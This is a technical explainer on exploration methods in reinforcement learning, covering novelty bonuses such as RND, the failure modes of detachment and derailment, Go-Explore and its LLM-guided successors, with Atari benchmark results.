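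The bonus in the Atari tests was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the estimated number of times the agent has seen a screen. This gives 0.5 for a new screen, about 0.05 after one sighting and about 0.005 after a hundred. One of the test games was Montezuma's Revenge, a game of traps, keys and locked doors in which most earlier agents scored close to zero. Within 50 million frames, the agent learned to reach 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

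### Measuring surprise

The second main kind of bonus rewards prediction errors. A neural network usually predicts badly on inputs unlike those it has trained on, so a large error suggests that a state is new. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, use two networks. The *target* network, f, has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen x into a list of numbers. The *predictor*, f̂, trains on the screens the agent visits and tries to reproduce the target's output. The bonus is the squared error:

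r_bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The numbers are arbitrary and only give the predictor something to learn. Its predictions improve with training, so the bonus for a screen shrinks as the agent sees more screens like it.

Burda and colleagues estimate future bonuses and future task rewards separately, which lets them treat the two differently when a game ends. They keep counting bonuses from later games, because an agent that loses all future bonuses when it dies may become too cautious to try a difficult jump. They count task rewards only until the current game ends, because otherwise the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat.

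Random network distillation (RND) averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge after 1.97 billion frames. The same learning algorithm, PPO, averaged 2,497 without a bonus, and an average human scores 4,753. Even without the task reward, RND agents consistently found more than half of the rooms.

### Detachment

A fading bonus can leave an agent with no way back to a place it has only half explored. Ecoffet and colleagues call this *detachment* and illustrate it with an agent that starts each episode between two mazes. The agent happens to enter the west maze first, and the bonus leads it through about half of that maze. Then a few random moves take it into the east maze, where everything is new, and it explores all of it.

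The unexplored half of the west maze still has its full bonus. But the agent has already used up the bonus on the path that leads there, and training on the east maze has probably overwritten what its network learned about the route, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. No bonus is left in the areas the agent usually visits, so exploration can stop with half of the west maze unseen.

The coffee robot can detach after a single step. Suppose it keeps stepping up to (2,1) and coming straight back. The sixth visit to (2,1) would yield a reward of −3 + 3/√6, or about −1.8, while waiting would yield about −1.7. A robot that maximizes only its next reward now stays at the wall permanently, although it has never entered (2,2), where the first visit would have yielded the full bonus of 3.

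Letting the bonus grow back over time does not reliably solve the problem, because the agent can exhaust the two mazes in the same order again. A replay buffer, which stores past experience so the algorithm can keep retraining on it, might also help. But Ecoffet and colleagues point out that the buffer would have to be large enough to keep experience from the west maze until the agent needed it, and very large buffers make training unstable. The mazes are a thought experiment, and Ecoffet and colleagues offered detachment as a hypothesis about why bonus methods had stalled on hard games.

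### Derailment

An agent may remember the route to a state it has visited and still fail to return, because its own random moves take it off course. Ecoffet and colleagues call this *derailment*. An agent trained with exploration bonuses still needs random moves, because it cannot seek out the bonus in a state until it has reached that state by chance.

Suppose the route to the edge of the known area takes 100 exact moves, and each one goes wrong with probability p. The agent then arrives with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is about 0.003% when p = 0.1 and about 37% when p = 0.01.

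Reducing the noise helps the agent arrive but makes it less likely to discover anything new once there. Suppose there are four possible moves, noise is equally likely to replace the policy's choice with any of the other three, and the agent can discover something new only by making two particular moves that its policy would not choose.

| Chance that a move goes wrong | Agent arrives | It then makes the two new moves | Both happen |
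|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 3 in 100,000 | 1 in 900 | 1 in 34 million |
| 0.02 throughout | 13 in 100 | 1 in 22,500 | 1 in 170,000 |
| 0.01 throughout | 37 in 100 | 1 in 90,000 | 1 in 246,000 |
| 0 on the way, then entirely random moves | always | 1 in 16 | 1 in 16 |

A noise level of 0.02 is about the best single setting, but it is still roughly 10,000 times worse than returning without noise and then exploring.

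Many engineers start with a lot of noise and reduce it during training. Ecoffet and colleagues explain why this does not help with distant states: the agent cannot reach them reliably until the noise is low, and by then it hardly explores from them. A policy that outputs probabilities could in principle act almost deterministically in familiar places and more randomly in new ones, but neural networks are often overconfident about inputs they have never seen. Designers can add a reward for spreading probability over more actions, but it applies along the whole route, so it causes derailment again. Ecoffet and colleagues also found signs of derailment in a simulated robot arm.

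### When the bonus misleads

An exploration bonus rewards novelty as a proxy for progress on the task, so it can fail as other proxies do. The standard example is the *noisy TV*. An agent that earns a bonus for failing to predict what it will see next can keep earning it forever by watching a television showing static, because static is unpredictable.

A screen like this can turn the coffee robot's search failure at a discount factor of 0.9 into a specification failure. Suppose the robot can see a flickering screen only from (2,0), and the screen gives it a bonus of 0.9 per step that never fades. Waiting is then worth −20 + 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = −11, slightly more than the −11.1 for the detour, so a perfect optimiser would stay and watch.

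Burda and colleagues saw something similar in Montezuma's Revenge. For comparison, they trained an agent whose bonus came from errors in predicting the next screen. Their version of the game has *sticky actions*, meaning it sometimes repeats the player's previous action at random. Near a doorway, the agent therefore can't predict whether one more step will take it into the next room. It learned to go back and forth between two rooms and finished with an average of 400 points, far below the 2,497 of the agent with no bonus.

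Random network distillation avoids this trap because the current screen fully determines the target's output. But a place that keeps producing new images can still attract an agent. *Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann et al., 2020) uses a maze whose walls change colour at random at every step, so an agent rarely sees the same screen twice. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong et al., 2022) uses a small map with the task reward at the top and a corridor at the bottom, where dots appear in new positions each episode. The RND agent spent its time in the corridor, which led to no task reward, and did worse than an agent without a bonus.

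Dangerous situations can also earn a high novelty bonus. Once the RND agent in Montezuma's Revenge had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it began jumping back and forth over a moving skull, slipping between laser gates, and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that the bonus for such moments stays high because they are hard to bring about and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

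A bonus can also be too weak. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once. Opening a door earns points immediately, but the way out lies behind two doors in a row, so the agent must leave two easier doors shut to save keys for them. The immediate points are deceptive because they lead the agent away from the much larger rewards of finishing the level. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for the lost points, and the agent only occasionally passed the level.

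### Letting the task reward set the weight

The right β therefore differs between tasks and can change during training. Chen and colleagues adjust it automatically with Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO). EIPO trains a policy to maximize total reward, including the bonus, while requiring it to earn as much task reward as the best policy trained on task reward alone.

Nobody knows that best policy in advance, so EIPO trains two policies in alternation. One maximises the task reward only. The other, the mixed policy, maximises

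(1 + α) × r_task + r_bonus

With α = 0, a point of task reward counts the same as a point of bonus, and with α = 9 it counts ten times as much. Write J for the average task return of each policy. From time to time, the algorithm updates α with a step size η:

α ← α − η(J_mixed − J_task-only)

If the bonus lowers the mixed policy's task reward, the bracket is negative and α rises, which reduces the bonus's influence. If exploring has helped the mixed policy earn more task reward than the other policy, α falls. To save data, EIPO runs only one policy at a time and estimates the other's return from the same experience, which works as long as the two behave similarly.

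In the corridor task, α fell for roughly the first half-million steps, levelled off when the agent found the goal, and then rose. EIPO beat both the RND agent and the agent without a bonus.

Chen and colleagues then ran the method on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game. They measured the probability that one method would outscore another, where 0.5 is a tie. RND had a 0.49 probability of outscoring plain PPO, so adding the bonus was about as likely to hurt as to help. EIPO with the same bonus reached 0.65. It also had a 0.59 probability of outscoring a version that faded the bonus out on a fixed schedule. In most games α rose over time, but in some, such as Carnival, it fell late in training and the score jumped.

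EIPO improved on easy games without losing much on hard ones. In the games where RND had beaten PPO, EIPO averaged 436 on a scale relative to PPO, and the best version with a fixed weight averaged 427. The error ranges are very large, so the two are effectively tied. A method that kept the two policies similar but dropped the constraint averaged 1.5, which suggests that the constraint accounts for most of EIPO's performance.

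EIPO still depends on a good exploration bonus, and its gains were less consistent when it used a different bonus. Its constraint also takes the task reward as given, so it can stop a bonus from distracting an agent but cannot fix a misspecified task reward.

### Bonuses against random moves on 60 Atari games

Bonus methods became known for their results on Montezuma's Revenge, but these usually came from different learning algorithms and amounts of training. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, held both fixed. They combined each bonus with Rainbow, a strong learning algorithm, trained every agent for 200 million frames and compared the results with ε-greedy exploration. They also tested noisy networks, the exploration method of Noisy DQN, which uses no bonus. The table gives some of the average scores a quarter of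 the way through training. The first four games are among the seven that researchers class as hard exploration games with sparse rewards.

| Game | ε-greedy | RND | Pseudo-counts | Next-state prediction | Noisy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,790 | 2,550 | 1,161 | 2,493 |
| Venture | 1,460 | 1,435 | 1,118 | 1,443 | 1,220 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 991 | 636 | 951 | 904 |
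| Private Eye | 128 | 320 | 949 | 12,156 | 96 |
| Seaquest | 4,916 | 5,037 | 19,228 | 3,332 | 4,433 |
| Asterix | 5,722 | 6,489 | 4,959 | 5,932 | 13,982 |
| Robotank | 62 | 62 | 5 | 61 | 64 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, every bonus eventually beat ε-greedy. RND and pseudo-counts both finished close to 5,000 points, so RND had no advantage over the older method. On the other six hard games, Taïga and colleagues found no overall benefit from the bonuses, despite a few high scores, such as in Private Eye, and ε-greedy clearly won in Gravitar. Across all 60 games, the bonuses improved performance in a few and hurt it about as much in others. Noisy networks gave the most consistent improvement.

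Results on Venture show how much the learning algorithm matters. In tests by Burda and colleagues, PPO scored 0 without a bonus and 1,859 with RND. With Rainbow, however, ε-greedy did as well as RND. Researchers had classed these games as hard because an older algorithm failed on them with ε-greedy exploration. Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow may make a bonus redundant because it replays rare but informative experiences more often. That cannot be the whole explanation, since Chen and colleagues found that PPO also did about as well without a bonus as with one.

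The bonuses may have done badly because Taïga and colleagues had first tuned them on Montezuma's Revenge. They retuned two of the bonuses on five other games, and scores improved on those five but not on easy games outside the set. When they extended training to a billion frames, most scores on the hard games levelled off or fell, and only RND kept improving on Montezuma's Revenge. They suspect that the bonuses had collapsed, leaving the agents with nothing to guide them. Detachment would produce this pattern, but they did not test for it.

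The comparison is not entirely fair to RND. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, notes that it used only the bonus formula and left out other techniques that had been critical to RND's original score. It also attributes the steadier results of noisy networks to the fact that they optimise the true reward and "not a proxy reward".

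### A memory that starts afresh each episode

Badia and colleagues designed Never Give Up so that the bonus never runs out. The agent keeps an *episodic memory*, a list of the states it has visited in the current episode, and empties it when the next episode starts. The bonus is

r_bonus = (1/√n) × m

where n is roughly the number of similar states in the memory. The multiplier m comes from the RND error and lies between 1 and 5, so states that the agent has rarely seen in its whole training can earn up to five times as much. A familiar state still pays on the first visit of each episode.

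To limit the exploration bonus an agent gets from random flicker, such as static on a television, a network first compresses each screen into a short description. It learns to do this by predicting which action the agent took between two consecutive screens. Flicker doesn't help with this prediction, so training does little to preserve it in the description, and it has little effect on the bonus.

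In the two-maze example, the agent earns a bonus along the path into the west maze again in every new episode, which removes one cause of detachment. But the memory stores states for comparison and doesn't record how to reach them. The agent could earn about the same bonus by touring the east maze, which it already knows. It earns the larger bonus at the western frontier only if it gets that far, and random moves can still take it off course on the way.

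A bonus that never fades would also change the best policy permanently. Badia and colleagues therefore train a family of policies in one network, each with a different weight β on the bonus, from zero to a maximum. The exploring policies gather experience, and the policy with β = 0 learns from it to maximise the task reward alone. The agent averaged 8,400 points on Pitfall, where earlier agents had scored nothing without human demonstrations or hand-made features. Ecoffet and colleagues leave this score out of their comparisons because the test did not use sticky actions, which make the game harder.

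Agent57 (2020) keeps the episodic memory of its predecessor, Never Give Up, and learns during training which of its policies to run. It reached human-level scores on all the standard Atari games, although Ecoffet and colleagues note that its tests were also mostly deterministic. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) still uses the Never Give Up bonus.

More recent work has changed the bonus or removed it. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) replaces RND's fixed target output with random draws from a normal distribution to make the bonus more consistent. Its analysis assumes that the targets for different states are independent, although a neural network tends to give similar states similar targets.

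Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation*, add random noise with an average of zero to the task reward instead of a novelty bonus, and reduce the noise as training goes on. They argue that a novelty bonus is close to random early in training anyway, because nearly every state is new. The noise pushes the policy in varied directions, and it helped two standard algorithms escape local optima in simulated robot tasks, with both sparse and dense rewards. Because the noise averages to zero whatever the agent does, the best policy stays the same even while the noise is present, which a novelty bonus doesn't guarantee. But the method keeps no record of where the agent has been, so an agent that has left a half-explored maze has no particular reason to go back.

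## How Go-Explore works

Unlike exploration bonuses, Go-Explore keeps a record of the places the agent has reached and the actions that led there, which prevents detachment. To prevent derailment, the agent returns to a stored place without exploring on the way and starts exploring only once it has arrived.

Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018) announced the algorithm in a blog post, *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, and the 2019 and 2021 papers developed it. The main version has two phases. The *exploration phase* looks for high-scoring sequences of actions in a simulator without randomness. The *robustification phase* then uses those sequences to train a neural network that can cope with randomness.

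### The exploration loop

Go-Explore groups similar states into *cells* and keeps an archive with one entry per cell. The entry holds a saved copy of the simulator's state, the path (the sequence of actions that led there from the start), and the total score along that path. With the Atari settings of 2021, the loop runs as follows:

```
put the starting state in the archive
repeat until the budget of game frames runs out:
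    choose a cell c with probability proportional to its weight W(c)
    restore the simulator state saved for c
    path, score = the path and score saved for c
    for up to 100 steps, or until the episode ends:
        with probability 0.95 repeat the last action,
            otherwise draw an action at random
        take the action, add it to path, add its reward to score
        d = the cell that contains the new state
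        if d is not in the archive,
           or score is higher than the score saved for d,
           or the scores are equal and path is shorter:
               save the new state, path and score for d
    add 1 to the count of every cell visited in this round
```

The agent repeats its last action 95% of the time, which keeps it moving in one direction. It picks a random action only about six times in a round of 100 steps, and each one lasts about 20 steps, or 1.3 seconds of play. For a simulated robot arm, Ecoffet and colleagues used rounds of 30 steps and a 90% chance of repeating. The exploration phase uses no neural network.

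Like MAP-Elites, Go-Explore keeps an archive of the best entry of each kind. MAP-Elites changes a stored policy and runs it again from the start, whereas Go-Explore continues a stored path from where it ended.

When Go-Explore finds a better path to cell B, such as a shorter one, the stored path to a later cell C still uses the old route to B. Ecoffet and colleagues explain that a cell covers many slightly different states, so the actions that once led from B to C may fail from the state where the new path reaches B.

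### Choosing where to return

In most of the 2021 experiments, the weight of a cell is

W = 1/√(C + 1)

where C is the number of rounds in which the agent has visited the cell. A cell visited in one round has a weight of 0.71 and a cell visited in 99 rounds has a weight of 0.1, so Go-Explore is seven times as likely to choose the newer one. The score plays no part in this choice.

The 2019 version used a longer formula. It gave each cell 1 point, plus w/√(v + 0.001) for each of three counts v, plus another weight w for each neighbouring cell missing from the archive. A tiny constant, left out here, kept every cell's chance of being selected above zero. Ecoffet and colleagues tuned the weights separately for each game and each kind of cell.

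| Weight w (2019) | Montezuma's Revenge, image cells | Pitfall, image cells | Montezuma's Revenge, hand-built cells | Pitfall, hand-built cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times chosen | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Times chosen since it last led to a new or better cell | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Times seen | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing horizontal neighbour | – | – | 0.3 | 1 |
| Missing vertical neighbour | – | – | 0.1 | 0 |
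| No cell at the same place with more keys | – | – | 10 | – |

The 0.001 gives a much higher score to cells that Go-Explore has never chosen. With image cells in Pitfall, such a cell scores about 64, while a cell chosen once without result scores 3.

One case kept extra terms in 2021. For Montezuma's Revenge with hand-built cells, the weight was

0.1^(L − l) × [W + (2 − h)/10 + k]

where l is the cell's level in the game, L is the highest level in the archive, and h is the number of its horizontal neighbours already stored. The bonus k is 1 for the cell with the most keys at its location and 0 for the others. A cell one level behind the leader therefore has a tenth of the weight it would otherwise have. These terms express the designers' own idea of progress, separately from the game's score.

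### Back on the coffee grid

In the coffee grid, a greedy robot with 10% random moves got from the wall at (2,0) to (2,2) only about once in 1,600 tries. If each square is its own cell, Go-Explore can return the robot to (2,1) once it has stored that cell. One random action then reaches (2,2) with probability 1/4, because the robot doesn't have to escape the trap again. The larger penalties on the detour don't matter, since Go-Explore ignores the score when it chooses a cell.

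Go-Explore repeats this step until it reaches the machine. The grid has 12 open squares besides the machine. Suppose Go-Explore chooses among the stored squares with equal probability and takes only one random action after each return. Its chance of extending a given route by one square is then at least 1/12 × 1/4, or 1 in 48. The shortest routes have eight moves, so it needs at most 8 × 48 = 384 returns on average. A robot that makes eight random moves from the start follows a given eight-move route an average of once in 65,536 tries.

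The gap widens with distance. By the same argument, Go-Explore needs at most about 4n² returns in a corridor n squares long, while random moves alone need about 4ⁿ tries.

### Cells made from shrunken images

The cells are obvious on a grid, but an Atari game has far too many screens to store one by one. The archive fills up with near-duplicates if every screen gets its own cell, and nothing counts as new if all screens share one.

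In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues converted each frame to greyscale and shrank it to 11 by 8 pixels with eight levels of brightness. Frames that became identical belonged to the same cell. They had chosen these settings by trial on Montezuma's Revenge, and the settings did not suit Pitfall, where many different rooms look alike. Go-Explore reached about 22 of Pitfall's 255 rooms and found no treasure. With 16 levels of brightness it reached up to 30 rooms, but then ran out of memory.

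The 2021 version therefore adjusts the width, height and number of brightness levels as it goes. At regular intervals it tries out new values on a sample of up to 10,000 recent frames and keeps those with the highest value of

O = H/L

H measures how evenly the frames are spread over the cells. If pᵢ is the share of frames in cell i and n is the number of cells, then

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ)/log n

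which is 1 for a perfectly even spread and close to 0 if nearly all the frames fall into one cell. L measures how far n is from a target T, which is a fixed fraction of the number of frames in the sample:

L = √(|n/T − 1| + 1)

With n = T, L is 1, so there is no penalty. With n = 2T, L is √2, or about 1.41, which cuts the objective by 29%.

Suppose the target is four cells. Settings that produce eight cells, with the frames spread evenly among them, score 1/1.41 = 0.71. Settings that produce exactly four cells but put 97% of the frames in one of them score only 0.12. L alone penalizes too few cells only lightly, since it never exceeds 1.41 when there are fewer than the target, but it reaches 3.16 when there are ten times too many. With these adjustable cells, Go-Explore found treasure in Pitfall.

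### Cells built from knowledge of the game

A designer who knows the task can define cells directly. For Pitfall, Ecoffet and colleagues used the room number and the character's rough position. For Montezuma's Revenge, they added the level, the keys in hand and the rooms where the character had found them. For the robot arm, a cell recorded the gripper's position, whether it was touching or grasping the object, whether the object was on the target shelf and, where relevant, how far the door and latch had moved.

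Finding the character's position and room takes little programming. In both games, the character can be located by searching the screen for pixels with a red value of 228, and it has entered a new room when its position suddenly changes from one edge of the screen to the other. With cells based on this information, the search visited all 255 rooms of Pitfall, partly because the room number distinguishes rooms that look the same. The network trained afterwards still receives only the screen as input.

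The knowledge is cheap, but it tells the search which differences matter, much as a behaviour description does in novelty search.

### Where the reward still steers the search

Go-Explore uses reward in the exploration phase through its replacement rule. When two paths lead to the same cell, it keeps the one with the higher score, or the shorter one if the scores are tied. On the coffee grid, a robot can reach (2,1) along the bottom row for a total penalty of 8, or by going up first for a penalty of 12. Go-Explore keeps the first path. Discarding the second does no harm, because both paths end in exactly the same place.

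Keeping only the higher-scoring path to each cell could do harm in Montezuma's Revenge, because the agent has to give up easy points to save keys for the last doors. If cells recorded only the room and position, a path that had used up its keys would have the higher score and would replace one that arrived with the keys in hand. Because the hand-built cells also record the keys, Go-Explore puts the two paths in different cells and keeps both. A misleading reward can therefore erase a useful path only when a higher-scoring path falls in the same cell.

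Pitfall shows the limits of this protection. In the 2019 runs with hand-built cells, the search took about two billion frames to find nearly every cell it would ever find. The score kept rising for another billion frames, only because better paths replaced worse ones, and then stopped below the maximum. Ecoffet and colleagues describe this as a local optimum, in which no extension of any stored path led to a higher score.

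Go-Explore also uses reward after exploration. In Atari, it extracts the shortest of the highest-scoring complete paths, and its second phase trains on the reward. With a discount factor of 0.5, the exploration phase would still find a path to the coffee machine, but training on the distance penalty would favour waiting at the wall.

### Robustification

A stored path is a fixed list of actions, so it fails as soon as the game behaves differently. Ecoffet and colleagues tested the final policies with sticky actions, which gave each step a 25% chance of repeating the previous action, and with a random delay of up to 30 frames at the start.

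To train a policy that can handle random conditions, Go-Explore uses the *backward algorithm* of Salimans and Chen, which needs an example of a successful run. The algorithm starts the agent near the end of the example and trains it there with PPO under random conditions. Once the agent scores at least as well as the example from that point, the algorithm moves the starting point a little earlier, and it repeats this until the agent can play the whole game. Sparse reward is no longer a problem because the agent always starts within reach of a reward it already knows how to get.

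Salimans and Chen used a single human demonstration. When Ecoffet and colleagues used a single path from Go-Explore in 2019, only 40% of their attempts on Montezuma's Revenge succeeded. They then took ten paths, each from a separate exploration run, and picked one at random for each training episode, and all five attempts succeeded. The 2021 version adds an eleventh, empty demonstration so that the agent sometimes plays from the beginning.

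The backward algorithm rewards the policy for scoring well rather than for imitating the example, so the policy can skip the example's dead ends and sometimes scores higher. But this phase, called robustification, takes more frames than the search. On Montezuma's Revenge with image cells, the 2019 runs that solved the first level took 640 million frames on average to do so, and robustification took 4.35 billion.

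Atari researchers usually clip rewards to between −1 and 1 so that the same settings work for every game, but clipping can make the rewards misleading. In Pitfall, a small mistake can lose the agent a single point while a treasure earns 2,000 to 5,000, and clipping gives the two equal weight. Since mistakes are common and treasures are rare, an agent trained on clipped rewards learns mainly to avoid mistakes. In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues instead multiplied all of Pitfall's rewards by 0.001, which keeps their proportions. In 2021, they used the scores found during exploration to calculate a multiplier for each game.

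### Returning with a policy

Go-Explore can return to a cell in three ways. The fastest is to restore the saved state. If the environment is deterministic but cannot restore a state, the agent can replay the stored actions. If the environment is random, the agent needs a *goal-conditioned policy*, a network that takes a target cell as an extra input and chooses actions to reach it.

*Policy-based Go-Explore*, which the 2021 paper introduced, trains a policy to return to stored cells during exploration. Distant goals proved too hard, so the agent is given the cells along the stored path as goals, one at a time. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching each goal and 3 for the last, on top of the game's own reward. Reaching any of the next nine cells on the path also counts, which lets the agent take shortcuts.

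After reaching the selected cell, the agent either takes random actions or uses the policy to pursue further goals, with equal probability. The policy gets better at exploring with practice because it has to learn how to jump over a given kind of obstacle only once. Over full training runs on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, the policy found about four times as many new cells as random actions did.

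The policy can get stuck if it becomes too sure of the wrong action. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore raise its randomness when progress stalls. The network gives each action a number, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns these numbers into probabilities. Policy-based Go-Explore first divides the numbers by

e = 1 + (0.01 × max(0, t − t₀))²

where t is the number of steps since the agent last reached a goal or, while exploring, last discovered a cell. The allowance t₀ is 50 steps during exploration. On the way back, it is the number of steps that the stored path took for the same stretch.

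Within the allowance, e is 1 and the policy's action probabilities don't change. The value of e rises to 2 at 100 steps over the allowance and to 5 at 200 steps over. If the policy gave one of two actions a probability of 99%, that would fall to 91% and then to 71%. If the agent is still stuck 1,000 steps after the increase began, the episode ends. An agent that keeps to its path gets none of this extra randomness, so it is less likely to derail.

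### The busy-highway problem

Searching without randomness can make a bad route look good. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a busy highway. It can take a bridge, which is a detour but always safe, or walk through the traffic, which no policy could do reliably.

Suppose a robot can cross a six-lane highway directly or take a longer route over a bridge, and each attempt to cross a lane succeeds half the time. A robot that must cross all six lanes in one attempt succeeds about once in 64 tries. Go-Explore saves its progress after every lane, so it needs about two attempts per lane, or 12 in total. Because the direct path is shorter, Go-Explore replaces the bridge path with it in every cell on the far side. Robustification then receives only examples that depend on a particular pattern of traffic, and training cannot make them reliable.

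The feature that gets the coffee robot round the wall also causes this trouble. When the traffic is random, the reward makes crossing by the bridge the best policy, so the reward isn't at fault. But the exploration phase works on a different problem, in which the traffic is fixed and dashing across the road is best, so even a perfect optimiser would choose to do that.

The two papers propose several remedies:

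- Give robustification more of the paths found during exploration, including some that use the bridge. Ecoffet and colleagues warn that if most of the stored experience depends on lucky crossings, this could be less efficient than learning from scratch.
- Use the policy-based version with random traffic. The robot then has to cross every lane again on each return, so it is unlikely to get far by luck.
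- Record how often the policy succeeds in reaching each cell, and let a new path replace an old one only when it is reliable.
- Keep restoring saved states, but run the exploration phase many times with different traffic and compare the sequences of cells. A route that works in most runs is probably safe.

Ecoffet and colleagues did not need the last two for their games and left them to future work. They report that unrepeatable luck was not a major obstacle in their experiments, but this is weak evidence about environments with more randomness than Atari.

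### The debate over resetting simulators

The 2018 announcement of Go-Explore led to a dispute about whether an agent should be allowed to restore saved states. Most earlier algorithms had faced randomness throughout training, while Go-Explore searched a deterministic game that it could reload at will. Lehman and colleagues reported that reloading let Go-Explore solve the first level of Montezuma's Revenge 45 times faster than replaying the stored actions would have. The advantage grows as paths get longer. The full 2019 runs on Pitfall with hand-built cells used 4 billion frames and would have needed about 1,060 billion with replay.

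Ecoffet and colleagues answer that the dispute over restoring saved simulator states confuses two kinds of problem. In the first, only the finished policy has to handle randomness. For example, engineers mostly train robots in simulators, because learning on a real robot is slow and can damage it, and they have no reason to avoid a simulator's save function if the final policy is reliable. In the second, saved states are unavailable because the agent has to learn in the real world or the researcher wants to study how animals learn. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest separate benchmarks for the two kinds and limit their 2019 claims to the first.

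That seems fair, but it means the main version's frame counts and scores are not directly comparable with those of algorithms trained under randomness. The policy-based version is better evidence, since it explored games with sticky actions, never restored a state, and still did well. However, Ecoffet and colleagues tested it only with hand-built cells, so their experiments don't show how Go-Explore performs on these games without either saved states or knowledge of the game.

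In some environments, even a perfect goal-conditioned policy could not reliably reach every goal. One example from the 2019 paper is poker, where no sequence of actions reliably gives a player two aces.

### Letting a model choose what is interesting

Researchers have since tried to replace the hand-made parts. In Latent Go-Explore (Gallouédec and Dellandréa, 2022), a neural network learns a compressed description of states, and the agent returns to regions of that description it has seldom visited. Lu, Hu and Clune (2024) object in *Intelligent Go-Explore* that the network needs regular retraining and could easily miss rare discoveries. They also mention HuGE, a 2023 method in which people say which of two goals looks better.

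Intelligent Go-Explore uses a large language model, GPT-4 in the main experiments, to make these decisions. The model reads a list of stored states and picks the most promising one. The program restores that state, and the model chooses a few actions, then decides which new states to keep. For each stored state, the program also lists the actions already tried there.

Lu and colleagues tested the effect of each decision by replacing it with a simple rule. In the Game of 24, the agent has to combine four numbers to make 24. In the BabyAI task, it has to put one object next to another in a grid world that it can only partly see. In the Cooking Game, it explores rooms described in text and prepares a meal. The table gives success rates.

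| Version | Game of 24 | BabyAI | Cooking Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Go-Explore | 100% | 84% | 92% |
| Random actions | 68% | 24% | 0% |
| Random choice of stored state | 96% | 48% | 76% |
| Every new state stored | 93% | 64% | 64% |
| Classic Go-Explore | 38% | 4% | 0% |

Choosing good actions mattered most. The comparison with classic Go-Explore is limited because the agents had only 150 steps in the Game of 24 and 250 in BabyAI, while the original algorithm relied on hundreds of millions. The results show that exploring with a language model takes far fewer steps, but they don't show that random exploration would fail with more time.

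The change also removes a safeguard. Classic Go-Explore stores every new cell and never reduces its chance of selection to zero, so a step that looks pointless stays available in case it turns out to be useful. A language model that filters out states it labels uninteresting could discard such a step. In these tests, though, filtering helped. Without it, the BabyAI archive grew about eight times as large.

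### Text games and computer use

*Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (Kim and Hwang, 2025) applies the idea to Jericho, a set of text adventure games with sparse rewards. Its system, GLoW, keeps an archive of states and the five highest-scoring complete attempts. A language model analyzes those attempts and records, for each important state, the score reached from there and how much more might be possible. A state where several good attempts have failed may rank high, because something valuable could lie beyond it.

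GLoW returns to the chosen state by replaying the stored actions, then makes three attempts from there. After each attempt, the language model compares it with the earlier ones and records which actions seem to have helped. In the game Zork I, for example, attempts fail at a troll in the cellar. Picking up a sword earns no immediate reward, but by comparing attempts the model can infer that the player needs it to get past the troll.

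The table compares GLoW with Kim and Hwang's own implementation of Intelligent Go-Explore, and with XTX, a 2022 descendant of Go-Explore that uses reinforcement learning instead of a language model. The scores for GLoW and Intelligent Go-Explore are averages over three runs.

| Game | Intelligent Go-Explore, 1,000 steps | GLoW, 1,000 steps | XTX, 800,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zork I | 44.3 | 73.0 | 103.4 |
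| Ludicorp | 28.3 | 73.7 | 78.8 |
| Deephome | 71.3 | 75.0 | 77.7 |
| Enchanter | 50.0 | 61.7 | 52.0 |
| Detective | 316.7 | 310.0 | 312.2 |
| Pentari | 30.0 | 30.0 | 49.6 |

GLoW scored higher than Intelligent Go-Explore in seven of the study's ten games, tied in one and scored lower in two. With only three runs per game, the smaller differences are weak evidence that either method is better.

Reward steers GLoW more than it steered the original algorithm, because the language model bases its analysis on the five highest-scoring attempts. If a game gave points for a dead end, those attempts could all lead there. Frequently returning to saved states provides some protection. In Ludicorp, GLoW scored 73.7 with three attempts per chosen state. With five, there could be as few as three returns in the whole run, and the score was 53.3. Kim and Hwang attribute such losses to a greater risk of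 getting stuck in local optima. With only one attempt per state, the model had nothing to compare, and the score fell to 34.0.

*Learning to Explore* (2026) uses a related idea to train agents that operate a computer. The agent can try out actions on the current page and keep notes on the pages it has seen. In one example, it makes an exploratory move at step five, recognises at step six that it is in the wrong place, goes back to an earlier state, and uses what it has learned to choose the right action at step seven. Going back is harder on a real computer than in a simulator because the agent cannot undo some actions, such as sending an email.

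## What the Go-Explore experiments show about misleading rewards

Pitfall is the clearest case of a deceptive reward in the Go-Explore experiments. Its 32 treasures are scattered across 255 rooms, and many ordinary actions lose a few points, while standing still loses none. Collecting every treasure without a penalty earns 112,000 points, so the game's score correctly ranks that policy above standing still, and an agent that stands still has failed at search.

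In the results Ecoffet and colleagues collected in 2019, DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, averaged −286 points. Later algorithms lost less, with A3C at −78, RND at −3 and Rainbow at 0. Better learning had raised the score no higher than what an agent earns by doing nothing. The only algorithms that scored above zero had learned from human demonstrations or played a version of the game without randomness.

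### Five results on Pitfall

The table gives the average score of the final policies from each version of Go-Explore. An average human scores 6,463 and an expert 47,821.

| Version | Cells | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Images, fixed shrinking | No treasure found |
| 2021 | Images, adjustable shrinking | 6,954 |
| 2019 | Hand-built from room and position | 59,494 |
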